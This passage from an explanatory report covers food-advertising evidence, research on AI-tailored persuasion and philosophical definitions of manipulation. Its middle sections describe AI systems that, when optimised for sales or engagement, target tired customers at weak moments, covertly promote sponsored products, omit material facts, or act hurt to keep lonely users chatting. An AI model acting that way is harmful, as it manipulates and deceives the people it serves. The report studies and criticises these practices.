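| Mytton and colleagues' forecast | Children, if all HFSS television ads before 9 p.m. disappeared | 9 |
| Taillie and colleagues' estimate from purchases | Whole households, under all parts of Chile's law | 36 |
| London estimate from purchases | Whole households, HFSS products only | 55 |

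The estimates from real purchases are much larger than the UK forecasts, partly because the forecasts count only the extra food that children eat soon after seeing ads. They leave out adults, who do most of the shopping, and any lasting change in children's tastes. The purchase estimates may also be too high. Chile's estimate includes the effects of labels and school rules, and London's depends heavily on the model used to calculate it.

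Buckland and colleagues cite a forecast that three years of London's transport ban would save £218 million in health and social care costs and add 16,394 years of life in full health. This forecast is at least as uncertain as the estimate of the ban's effect on purchases that it starts from. If the real effect was closer to 1% than to 6.7%, the benefits would be much smaller.

Paraje and colleagues use a forecast from Mexico to argue that Chile's law may eventually have a larger effect than they measured. The forecast was that similar policies would cut about 37 calories per person per day and lower obesity by nearly 5 percentage points over five years. The calorie cut is close to the reduction in purchases that Taillie and colleagues estimated in Chile. But the forecast depends on families eating less for years, and the studies haven't yet followed Chilean families long enough to show that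 they do.

### Evidence from other countries

Boyland, McGale and colleagues (2022) reviewed 44 studies of mandatory and voluntary policies in *Systematic review of the effect of policies to restrict the marketing*, the review behind WHO's 2023 guideline. They concluded that the policies may reduce purchases of unhealthy food and can limit children's exposure to marketing.

There is less evidence on purchases than on exposure, and less still on diet and weight. Of the 44 studies, 37 measured exposure, five measured purchases and one measured diet. None reported on body weight or obesity, according to a later review, *Would Reducing Children's Exposure to Food Advertising Prevent Unhealthy Weight Gain?* The search for studies ended in March 2020, before researchers had published the London, Bristol and Chilean weight results.

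The studies measured outcomes in such different ways that the team could not calculate an average effect and counted results instead. WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as very low overall, but the team rated it one step higher, as low, for purchases. These ratings mean the true effects could be quite different from the estimates, not that the policies failed.

Like the Quebec study, a British study of the earlier television limits covered purchases. The researchers estimated that, under the statutory limits, people in households with children each spent £14.90 less per quarter on HFSS food. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that HFSS products kept roughly the same share of the ads children saw. Either exposure fell more than that finding suggests, or something else reduced the spending.

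Most of the 44 studies looked at television. Only four covered digital marketing, and all of those examined websites. None measured ads in social media feeds or apps.

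## How do AI systems tailor persuasion to one person?

The food studies mostly measured ads that thousands of people saw in the same form. A delivery app, by contrast, can send each customer a different message at a different time. The software collects data about a person, infers their traits and current state, and chooses when to send a message. It then chooses or writes the words, records the response and adjusts.

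Nesta's *Four ways the digital advertising environment is changing* (2026) draws on interviews with eight advertising insiders. They said the industry used to buy space in a channel, such as a television slot, and now follows the individual. Brands increasingly use personal data to learn when someone is "literally on the verge of buying something". Several said clients want an immediate return, so money is moving from ads that build a brand to ads that prompt a purchase on the spot. The interviews show what advertisers are trying to do, but not how often they succeed.

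### A pizza message at 10:45 p.m.

Nesta worries that a pizza company could estimate when a customer is tired or stressed and send a notification at that moment. This is Nesta's illustration, not a practice that an insider reported. A similar invented case, a nurse who uses a food delivery app after late shifts, shows how each step could work.

The app stores the time, price and contents of all the nurse's orders. It also logs when she opens it, what she scrolls past and which notifications she taps. Companies can fill gaps by guessing. Kopp describes "probabilistic tracking", in which software infers from limited evidence that, for example, a phone and a laptop belong to the same person. If the app has a chatbot, the nurse may tell it that she has just finished a twelve-hour shift.

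From these records the software infers traits, such as a liking for pizza, and passing states, such as tiredness. It can respond to tiredness without labelling it, perhaps because millions of other customers who opened the app late, scrolled for two minutes and ordered nothing, then responded well to an offer of something quick and filling. Kopp distinguishes lasting profiles from inferences that software makes, uses and discards within seconds. If the company discards its guess about tonight, the nurse won't find it in her records, and privacy laws written around stored data may not cover it.

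Next, the software chooses when to send the message. A simple rule is to pick the moment when she is most likely to order. A more profitable one looks at how much the message changes that chance, which marketers call uplift:

(chance of an order with the message − chance without it) × profit per order

Suppose a seller earns £3 from each order. At 6 p.m., a nurse has a 28% chance of ordering without a message and a 30% chance with one, so the message is worth 0.02 × £3 = 6p. At 10:45 p.m., her chance is 10% without a message and 25% with one, so the message is worth 0.15 × £3 = 45p. Software that targets people who are already likely to buy would message her at 6 p.m. Software that maximizes uplift, the increase in her chance of ordering caused by the message, would choose 10:45 p.m., when she is easier to sway. Better measurement can therefore make the targeting of weak moments more precise.

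After sending the message, the company records whether she opened it, what she bought and how quickly. It can also withhold the message from a random group of similar customers and compare their orders with those of customers who received it. This lets the company directly measure what customers would have bought without the message, which researchers studying food advertising bans have had to estimate. The company then uses the results in its next predictions for her and for people who behave like her.

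### Choosing, writing or talking

The message can come from three kinds of system. The first, a prediction model, picks from finished ads. The company's staff might write twenty notifications, and the model estimates which one is most likely to get the nurse to order. A person has read all twenty, and a regulator could ask to see them. But nobody has reviewed which customers get which message, or when.

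A language model can write a new message for a single customer. Given her usual order and the time of night, it might write "Late one again? Your usual can be there before your shoes are off." No one at the company may have read the message before she does, so checking the approved ads would reveal little. An investigator would need the instructions given to the model and a log of what it wrote.

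A chatbot can respond to her objections. If she types that she ought to eat something healthier, it could suggest a salad, or reply that one pizza won't hurt after a day like hers. Kopp says such systems differ from earlier advertising in three ways. They adjust to a person's responses during the conversation, can remember across sessions what worked, and can vary the method of persuasion as well as the product. For example, they might tell one customer that an offer is about to end and another that her friends love the restaurant. Experiments have begun to measure whether this makes the messages more persuasive.

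### How a sales target finds weaknesses

A company can end up exploiting tired customers without anyone deciding to. Suppose the app tests two messages and gets these results:

| Message | Orders per 1,000 rested customers | Orders per 1,000 tired customers |
|---|---|---|
| "Fresh salads, free delivery" | 40 | 25 |
| "Long day? 20% off pizza for the next 15 minutes" | 35 | 90 |

If there are equal numbers of rested and tired customers and the software can't tell them apart, it will send everyone the pizza message, which averages 62.5 orders per 1,000, against 32.5 for the salad message. If it can tell them apart, it will send the salad message to rested customers and the urgent pizza message only to tired ones, raising the average to 65. Nobody programmed the software to detect tiredness, and its designers may not know that it does.

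A high order rate doesn't prove exploitation, because many tired people are glad they ordered a pizza. But the order data doesn't show which customers regret their orders. Suppose the company asked the next morning, and 75 of the 90 tired people who ordered pizza wished they hadn't, compared with 3 of the 25 who ordered salad. Counting only the orders that people were still happy with, salad would lead 22 to 15. The company could train its software on that measure, but it would have to survey customers and accept fewer sales, whereas it gets the order data for free.

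Kopp points out that a platform can steer an ad toward teenagers without knowing who is a teenager. If teenagers click on energy drink ads more than adults do, software that optimizes for clicks will show them more of those ads.

Software that picks from a fixed list of messages can't send anything more exploitative than the worst message on the list. Tuning a language model to increase sales removes that limit. The model writes many versions, the company sends them, and training makes the model more likely to use wording like that of the versions that led to sales. If false deadlines or appeals to loneliness sell, the model will produce more of them. A ban on mentioning a customer's mood would stop "you sound exhausted", but the model could still learn to send "you've earned it" late at night, if that is when it works best.

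Training on how long users stay creates a similar problem for companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner. A reply that ends with a question, or sounds hurt when the user says goodnight, may keep the conversation going. If lonely users talk the longest, they will supply most of the training data, and the model will adapt to them more than to anyone else.

This argument about incentives doesn't show that a particular company's system behaves this way. A company that cares about next year's orders also has a reason to hold back, because a customer who gets too many late-night offers may mute or delete the app. That protects people who get annoyed, but it does less for someone who regrets each order and keeps ordering.

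The techniques also have good uses, which makes them hard to ban outright. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that models trained on average preferences serve nobody especially well. An expert and a beginner need different explanations, and someone making an urgent decision needs a different answer from someone browsing. Gârbacea wants models to learn from signals such as engagement and edits, and to detect a user's state. A system that detects that the nurse is exhausted could use this to give her a shorter answer or to sell her a pizza. Gârbacea accepts that such personalization could enable psychological manipulation but thinks that limits which apply to every user can manage the risk.

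### What companies were using in late 2026

OpenAI publishes more than most companies about how its advertising works. It began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and over 1.2 billion people were using ChatGPT each week. Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reports that OpenAI aims to earn $2.5 billion from ads in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

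EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how ads are chosen and shown in ChatGPT. Software converts the conversation into search queries and lists of numbers that represent its meaning, then uses them to find matching ads. A language model also analyzes the chat and suggests ads. Some filters remove ads that break targeting or policy rules, and others check relevance and likely engagement. An auction then determines which ad appears and what the advertiser pays. The ad appears below ChatGPT's reply, with a neutral introduction written by a different model.

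This is mainly a prediction model choosing among finished ads, but OpenAI is adding features of the other two kinds. MediaPost's *OpenAI Unveils New, Autonomous Ad Enhancements* (2026) reports that OpenAI can now change an advertiser's headline or translate its text to make an ad more relevant. Advertisers can also create ads by typing a few prompts. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a person who clicks an ad chat with the advertiser's chatbot.

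Smartly, an advertising technology firm that works with OpenAI, already offers some clients a similar format on Meta's platforms. Smartly says the format brings in five times as many sales as Meta's basic ads, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI and Smartly partnership is a glimpse at the future of ChatGPT*. This figure is a poor guide to how persuasive the chat is, because Smartly sells the format and people willing to chat with a shopping agent may already have been closer to buying.

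OpenAI has also moved from matching ads to topics toward pursuing sales. When the test began, OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said the company matched ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier responses to ads, and would show the most relevant one first. OpenAI's help page now also lists advertisers' bids as a ranking factor. *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's guide for advertisers, says they can pay for views, aim for clicks, or have the system seek "conversions", or actions such as purchases. An ad system that learns from purchases could pick up the pattern in the pizza example, although OpenAI's filters may prevent some of it.

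Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers can't see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, and that the company has no plans to report which prompts led to an ad. This protects users' privacy, but it also means that a pizza chain couldn't find out whether its ads were appearing mostly in the chats of exhausted people.

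Information from chats can also affect ads elsewhere, as it already does on Meta's apps. The advertising firm StackAdapt lets brands show television and display ads to people who have seen their ad in ChatGPT. Rijo (2026) notes in *StackAdapt lets advertisers retarget ChatGPT ad viewers on CTV and display* that there is no explanation of how the firm matches an ad view in ChatGPT to a person, while OpenAI says it gives advertisers only aggregate data.

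Shopping agents go further, because they can choose products and sometimes pay for them. Kopp lists OpenAI's Instant Checkout and Google's Universal Commerce Protocol among the systems that let people buy within the conversation. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, a guide from the IPA, a British advertising trade body, includes an industry estimate that AI agents help with $944 billion of spending in 2026, though that total depends heavily on what counts as help.

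One of Nesta's insiders imagined telling a smart speaker to "fill the fridge" and only approving the final basket. Nesta fears that unhealthy food would dominate such baskets if the software were optimized for instant engagement. But an agent that buys a week's food from a list could instead protect the nurse from the choices she makes when she's tired at 10:45 p.m. The outcome depends largely on whether the company that owns the agent earns more when she buys one product instead of another.

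### Young people

Kopp's June 2026 report covers the whole process as it affects children and teenagers. It focuses on California because many of the companies are based there. It cites figures that 64% of American teenagers have used AI chatbots and 30% use them daily, while only about half of parents know that their teenagers use them. Black and Hispanic teenagers are more likely than white teenagers to use chatbots, and Kopp argues that automated targeting also shows these teenagers more ads for unhealthy products.

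The Center for Digital Democracy, which published the report, campaigns for stronger protection of privacy and civil rights online, and the report is partly a case for new laws. It lists seven companies as confirmed or likely to combine AI chat with advertising: Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Snap and xAI. The list doesn't show how many of them both place ads in chats and use chats to target ads, or how many serve these ads to children. Kopp also says that Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max, which choose who sees an ad and in what format, assess people's susceptibility. These systems predict who will respond to an ad, but people may respond because they want the product, not because they are susceptible.

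Kopp warns that what teenagers tell companion chatbots when seeking emotional support can become a signal for advertisers, though this is a possibility, not a documented case. Kopp's main proposal would cover such a case in advance by limiting what AI systems may do to minors. The limits would apply whatever data companies hold, because software can infer a child's weak points from other people's behavior.

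### What OpenAI says it does not do

OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) states that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that the company never sells users' data to advertisers, and that "we do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". Users can turn off personalization or pay for a version without ads. OpenAI does not show ads to users who say they are under 18 or whom it predicts to be. During its test of ads, it also kept them out of conversations about sensitive topics such as health, mental health and politics.

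*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, objects that users can't check OpenAI's promise about answers because they can't inspect the training that might tilt a reply toward a product. The center also doubted that advertisers would settle for a labeled box. The Sponsored Agents test partly supports that doubt, though the advertiser's chatbot appears only after a click. OpenAI keeps its ad software separate from the software that writes answers, which makes tilted answers less likely, but outsiders still can't verify it.

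The commitment on time spent covers ChatGPT, but the ad system can still optimize for clicks and purchases. The exclusions for sensitive topics depend on the subject of a conversation, not the user's state. If the nurse asks ChatGPT for a quick dinner at 10:45 p.m., the topic is food, and OpenAI itself gives a chat about recipes as an example of a suitable place for an ad.

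## How much does tailoring add to AI persuasion?

AI systems can be very persuasive, but in most experiments so far, giving them information about the person has added little. Nearly all of those experiments measured opinions after a single session. There is much less evidence about purchases, and almost none about tailored messages that someone receives for months.

Measuring both how persuasive AI is and how much tailoring adds takes three groups of people. Suppose average support for a policy, on a scale from 0 to 100, is 50 among people who chat with an AI about gardening, 59 among people who read the AI's generic case for the policy, and 60 among people who read a case the AI tailored to them. The AI's total effect is 10 points, and tailoring accounts for 1 of them. Without the group that reads the generic case, all 10 points can look like the effect of tailoring.

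### How persuasive is AI to begin with?

Early comparisons found AI about as persuasive as people. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. The standardized difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 (interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied a lot between studies, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which are now very old. Only one of the seven studies gave the AI any personal information, so the pooled figure doesn't measure how much tailoring adds.

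Newer models are more persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a policy by text with either an AI or a human who was trying to change their mind. About 14 minutes with the AI raised agreement by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. That was 8.2 points more than members of the public managed, and 4.6 more than elite debaters who had chosen the topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000.

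The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it supplies. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human replies. Under those limits, it was no more persuasive than the debaters were after coaching.

AI can also persuade people to act. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, chatbots urged UK adults to sign real petitions on issues such as nuclear disarmament. The chats raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the chatbot versions that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Providing information was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. Most experiments on tailoring measure opinions, so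 their results may not apply to actions.

Researchers told all these chatbots to persuade, so the results show what AI can do, not how often a model would try it unprompted.

### Where tailoring seemed to help

Some of the first evidence for tailoring came from *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, the 2024 paper with the automated toothpaste ad. Across seven small studies, ChatGPT wrote messages matched to people's traits, such as personality, political orientation and moral values, on subjects from consumer products to health. These messages changed attitudes and stated intentions more than unmatched ones did, but the studies did not measure actual behavior.

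The best-known result comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear uniforms, for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with these details than against a human without them. This is the source of the widely quoted figure that GPT-4 was more persuasive 64.4% of the time, which leaves out ties:

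1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 0.644

That comparison changes two things at once, the type of opponent and the information it had. GPT-4 without the details raised the odds by 21.9% compared with a human, a difference that could easily be chance. The gain from tailoring is the ratio of the two results:

1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.49

or odds about 49% higher. The original paper called this gain statistically significant. In September 2026 the same team, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, reported a calculation error and withdrew the claim. The interval runs from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher, so the data are compatible with no gain from tailoring and also with a doubling of the odds. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to settle the matter.

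Two experiments with real money in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) also had mixed results. Participants read six charity appeals, some by GPT-4.5 and some by human writers, and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals matched the reader's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some matched the opposite kind of person. In the first experiment, matched appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, against 11.1% for generic appeals, a gain of about a quarter of a cent, though readers rated GPT-4.5's matched and generic appeals as equally persuasive. Because all six appeals competed for the same 10 cents, the gain shows which charity people preferred, not that tailoring made them more generous overall.

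The largest reported gain came from data that people didn't know they were giving. Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, had 24 people argue with GPT-4 Turbo while wearing a virtual reality headset. In half the conversations, the headset secretly sent the chatbot the person's heart rate and pupil size, and the chatbot was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone.

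Participants rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (interval 0.66 to 2.17). Their opinions moved less, by an extra 0.57 points toward the chatbot's side (0.06 to 1.07) across all the conversations. When the researchers revealed the sensing halfway through, the gap in felt persuasiveness shrank to 0.33 points, but there was no clear sign that the effect on opinions shrank. If that holds up, people who learn about hidden tailoring may feel less persuaded and still change their minds as much. The experiment is too small to be sure, and participants may have been tired of arguing by the last two conversations, which always came after the revelation.

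It is also unclear whether the bodily signals caused the gain. The chatbot asked fewer questions when it had them, so it may simply have sounded more confident. The researchers could have tested this by giving the chatbot another person's heart rate, but they didn't.

### Where tailoring added little

*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) compared political messages that GPT-4 tailored to readers' personal attributes with generic ones. Both kinds were persuasive, but the tailored messages were no more so, however many attributes GPT-4 used. After other researchers warned against reading too much into this result, Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that a gain might appear with better models or methods. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and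 colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The strongest evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues, typically for nine minutes, and rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers tested three kinds of tailoring: putting the person's starting opinion and reasons in the model's instructions, training models on conversations labelled with personal data, and training a second model to use that data to pick the most persuasive of several draft replies.

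Tailoring added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no tailoring method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The effect is real, since the interval excludes zero, but other changes added much more.

| Change to the AI | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Using information about the person | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
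| Training a second model to pick the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of sending a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o of about the same size | 3.50 |

The number of checkable claims predicted persuasion well, with each extra claim associated with about 0.30 more points. Using all the personal information therefore added about as much persuasion as one or two more claims. The claims didn't have to be true. When the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

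A smaller experiment also suggests that training matters more than tailoring. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, gave 835 Americans short texts on ten divisive issues, and fitted every AI-written text to the reader's profile. GPT-4's texts changed opinions no more than neutral ones did, but training a small model on persuasive arguments made its texts more effective by 0.30 standard deviations. The experiment included no untailored AI texts, so the researchers couldn't measure how much the profiles added.

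### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from what the tailored message is compared with. If the generic message is weak, a tailored one has more room to improve on it. A comparison with a message meant for someone else exaggerates the gain even more, because a mismatched message can do harm and make tailoring look useful. In the first charity experiment, matched appeals raised more money than mismatched ones but no more than generic ones.

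Most experiments tailored messages using a few facts about the person, such as age and politics. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the most persuasive argument for a policy may be the same for everyone, and that GPT-4 may misjudge what a particular group believes. None of these experiments gave an AI the kind of history that a delivery app keeps on each customer, so they may underestimate what a company could do. But the 707-issue study tested three methods, from simple to elaborate, and the elaborate ones gained no more.

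Even a chatbot with no profile of a person responds to what that person says. The "untailored" AI in the conversation studies was therefore already adapting to each person, and the 0.43 points measure only what extra personal data adds. Part of the gain of about 3 points from holding a conversation comes from tailoring in this broader sense, but it is unclear how much, because a conversation also gives the AI more time and lets it make more claims.

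The last difference is that tailoring may sway purchases more easily than opinions. A voter who hears a case for lower taxes may already hold a considered view, while someone choosing between two snacks may care so little which one they get that a tailored sentence is enough to decide it.

### Ads and real choices

*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads made by AI with ads made by human experts. In one experiment, with 400 people, the ads were tailored to readers who scored high on openness or neuroticism, and readers preferred the AI's ads 51.1% of the time, a statistical tie. In another, with 800 people, the ads used general techniques such as appeals to authority or scarcity, and readers preferred the AI's ads 59.1% of the time. These results don't show that general techniques beat tailoring, because the ads in the second experiment also combined pictures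 with text, and neither experiment compared a tailored AI ad with a generic one. The researchers measured which ads people liked and what they said they would buy, not actual purchases.

The best experiment on real choices shows that a chatbot can strongly steer shoppers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers picked a book to keep from a real catalog. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

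| How readers found a book | Chose a sponsored book |
|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to promote sponsored books | 61.2% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Same, told to hide that it was promoting them | 40.7% |

The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbot was steering people toward books with no special merit. The labels made no statistically significant difference, which supports the suspicion, based on the food research, that telling people they are seeing an ad does little to protect them. Only 22.3% of readers noticed any bias when the chatbot promoted books openly but without labels, and 14.6% did when it tried to hide the promotion.

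In the food debate, this is called brand switching. Everyone had to choose a book, so the experiment couldn't show whether a chatbot makes people buy more books. When the researchers offered to swap the book for a dollar, between 30% and 39% of readers kept their book, depending on the group, and those who had used a persuading chatbot were about as likely to keep it as the others. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuading chatbot. Most of those who had first kept their book therefore still wanted it, although a free e-book matters much less than a loan or a daily soft drink.

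The researchers didn't test tailoring separately. All the persuading chatbots could respond to what each reader asked for, so tailoring may account for some of the jump from 26.8% to 61.2%. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025), a report on field experiments at an online retailer, AI-written product titles in Google ads did not significantly change sales, but none of these experiments measured how much tailoring adds when people spend their own money.

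### Children and people in distress

None of these experiments tested tailored persuasion on children, or on people chosen because they were lonely, ill or in debt. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short chats changed people's moral judgments, and that the changes were still present about two weeks later. But the 47 people who returned for the follow-up had an average age of 23, and none reported a history of mental disorder.

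A small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. If tailoring moved 1 person in 100 by 43 points and had no effect on the other 99, the average gain would be the same 0.43 points that the 707-issue study found. The published averages don't rule this out. In the expert-persuader study, the AI's advantage over humans was statistically significant in 45 of 49 subgroups defined by age, politics, personality and similar traits, so the advantage isn't confined to a few types of adult. But the participants were volunteers in a paid survey, and the study compared AI with human persuaders, not tailored with generic messages.

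### What months of exposure would do

A regulator would want to know how a year of such messages affects one person, but most experiments last less than an hour. The best evidence on longer exposure is Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They had 3,160 registered voters use a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, which they had built, for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some people's chatbots to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Other people had one openly persuasive conversation about it at the end.

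Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on the policy, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden persuasion had few chances to work because the chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation prompts to create openings.

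The UK government estimated the effect of food advertising by multiplying the effect of each minute by the number of minutes. The same method would give a badly wrong answer here. Among people who finished the study, the hidden instruction raised the share who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If each of them had reacted as people did to the open conversation, the average effect would have been

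0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

or about five times what Velez and colleagues measured. A remark in passing is weaker than a long argument. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings also heard more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

People who used the hidden persuader were also slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. This gives a company some reason to hold back, at least on politics.

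The same limits may not apply to selling. Basic income seldom comes up when someone plans a trip, but food comes up every time someone opens a food delivery app. Customers also expect the app to recommend things, so a sales pitch may not seem out of place.

The effects of persuasion also fade. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. This is reassuring about a single conversation meant to change someone's politics, but less reassuring about purchases, because a message about pizza only has to work for the two minutes it takes to order. If it works a little on each of a hundred evenings, the person will eat more pizza even if each effect is gone by morning.

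Researchers have started to follow people for longer, but their studies don't yet answer this question. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for advice on five days. Those whose chatbot remembered earlier chats or had survey information about them differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. *Talk2AI* (2026) is a dataset of 770 Italian adults who each discussed one subject with an AI in four weekly conversations. Neither project covers shopping. None of these experiments tested software that times messages for weak moments, such as the 10:45 p.m. notification to a tired nurse, and timing may matter more than the message content they did test.

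Small effects are also hard for outsiders to detect. Suppose a generic notification leads 5.0% of customers to order and a tailored one leads 5.1% to order. (These figures are invented.) A company that sends a billion notifications a year would gain a million orders. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of people needed in each group for a good chance of detecting the difference:

16 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.001² = 760,000

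This test would need 1.52 million people across its two groups, about 20 times the 76,977 participants in the 707-issue study. A delivery company with ten million customers could run it in a few days.

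## What counts as manipulation by an AI model?

A delivery company can learn from its own tests how many extra orders a message brings in. The tests won't show whether the message manipulated anyone, because honest advice can raise orders too. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers still disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Three invented cases show where the definitions differ:

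- The pizza message: at 10:45 p.m. a delivery app sends a tired nurse "Long day? 20% off pizza for the next 15 minutes." The offer is genuine. Software picked the words and the moment because they bring in the most orders, and nobody told it to look for tired people.
- The snack recommendation: a user who has told a chatbot that they are dieting asks for a snack. The chatbot suggests the fruit and nut cereal bar that failed the UK nutrient test. It says, truthfully, that the bar contains fruit and fiber. It doesn't mention that more than a third of the bar is sugar, or that the manufacturer pays for recommendations.
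- The stop-smoking message: a smoker tells a health service's chatbot that he is afraid of not seeing his daughter grow up. The chatbot builds its advice around that fear, using accurate figures for his risk of dying early.

### Hidden influence

The most influential definition, from *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), treats manipulation as hidden influence. The paper contrasts it with persuasion, which offers reasons or incentives that a person can weigh, and coercion, which removes every acceptable option but one. In both cases, the person knows they are being influenced. A manipulator changes someone's decision without their awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness such as guilt or a mental shortcut. On this definition, the manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden. Targeting one person's particular weaknesses makes manipulation more worrying, but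 isn't required.

Susser and colleagues give two examples about drinking. In the first, friends parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. This is not manipulation, because the person can see what the friends are doing and decide. In the second, friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that someone who worries about their weight will see them and stay sober. This is manipulation, even though the person agrees that they shouldn't drink.

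The snack recommendation clearly fits this definition. An influence counts as hidden if it defeats assumptions people can usually rely on, and the dieter assumes that the chatbot chose the bar to suit a diet. The pizza message is harder to classify because the nurse can see that the app wants to sell her a pizza, but not why the offer came at that moment. Susser and colleagues discuss a leaked Facebook document from 2017, which reportedly described how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt like failures. They call that practice manipulative because few teenagers would know why they were seeing that ad then. Facebook denied targeting ads this way. The pizza message works similarly, except that nobody planned it. The stop-smoking message is open, unless the chatbot learned of the smoker's fear from somewhere he wouldn't expect, such as his chats with another service.

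Many familiar forms of manipulation aren't hidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, updated March 2026) points to nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips, which are hard not to notice. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who recognizes a guilt trip and gives in has either faced coercion or acted on bad reasons. This keeps the definition consistent, but the definition then excludes a companion chatbot that acts hurt whenever a lonely user says goodnight, if the user understands what it is doing.

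It is also unclear how much a company has to reveal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packs must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because smokers can guess roughly why the warnings are there. But the influence would be hidden if the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the warnings to turn smokers into drinkers.

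*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) uses a narrower test, in which an AI system manipulates when it covertly steers a user toward an objective that the user doesn't know about. The pizza message isn't manipulation under this test, since every customer knows that a pizza app wants to sell pizza. Definitions based on secrecy differ on whether the goal must be secret or a secret method is enough.

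### Influence that weakens reasoning

Another long-standing idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis or a subliminal message that makes people buy cola, but almost nothing that people ordinarily call manipulation. A guilt trip, for example, works partly because its target thinks about it. A looser version covers any non-rational influence, but that includes dressing up for a job interview and showing smokers pictures of diseased lungs. Philosophers can avoid this problem by treating emotions as part of reasoning, but they are then back to the original question of which emotional appeals are fair.

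The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 2025 that manipulation works by inducing a mistake, such as a false belief or an unwarranted emotion. He also counts giving in against one's better judgment as a mistake, which is how he explains nagging and peer pressure. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way, since a parent who buys a nagging teenager a phone may sensibly decide that a quiet house is worth the money.

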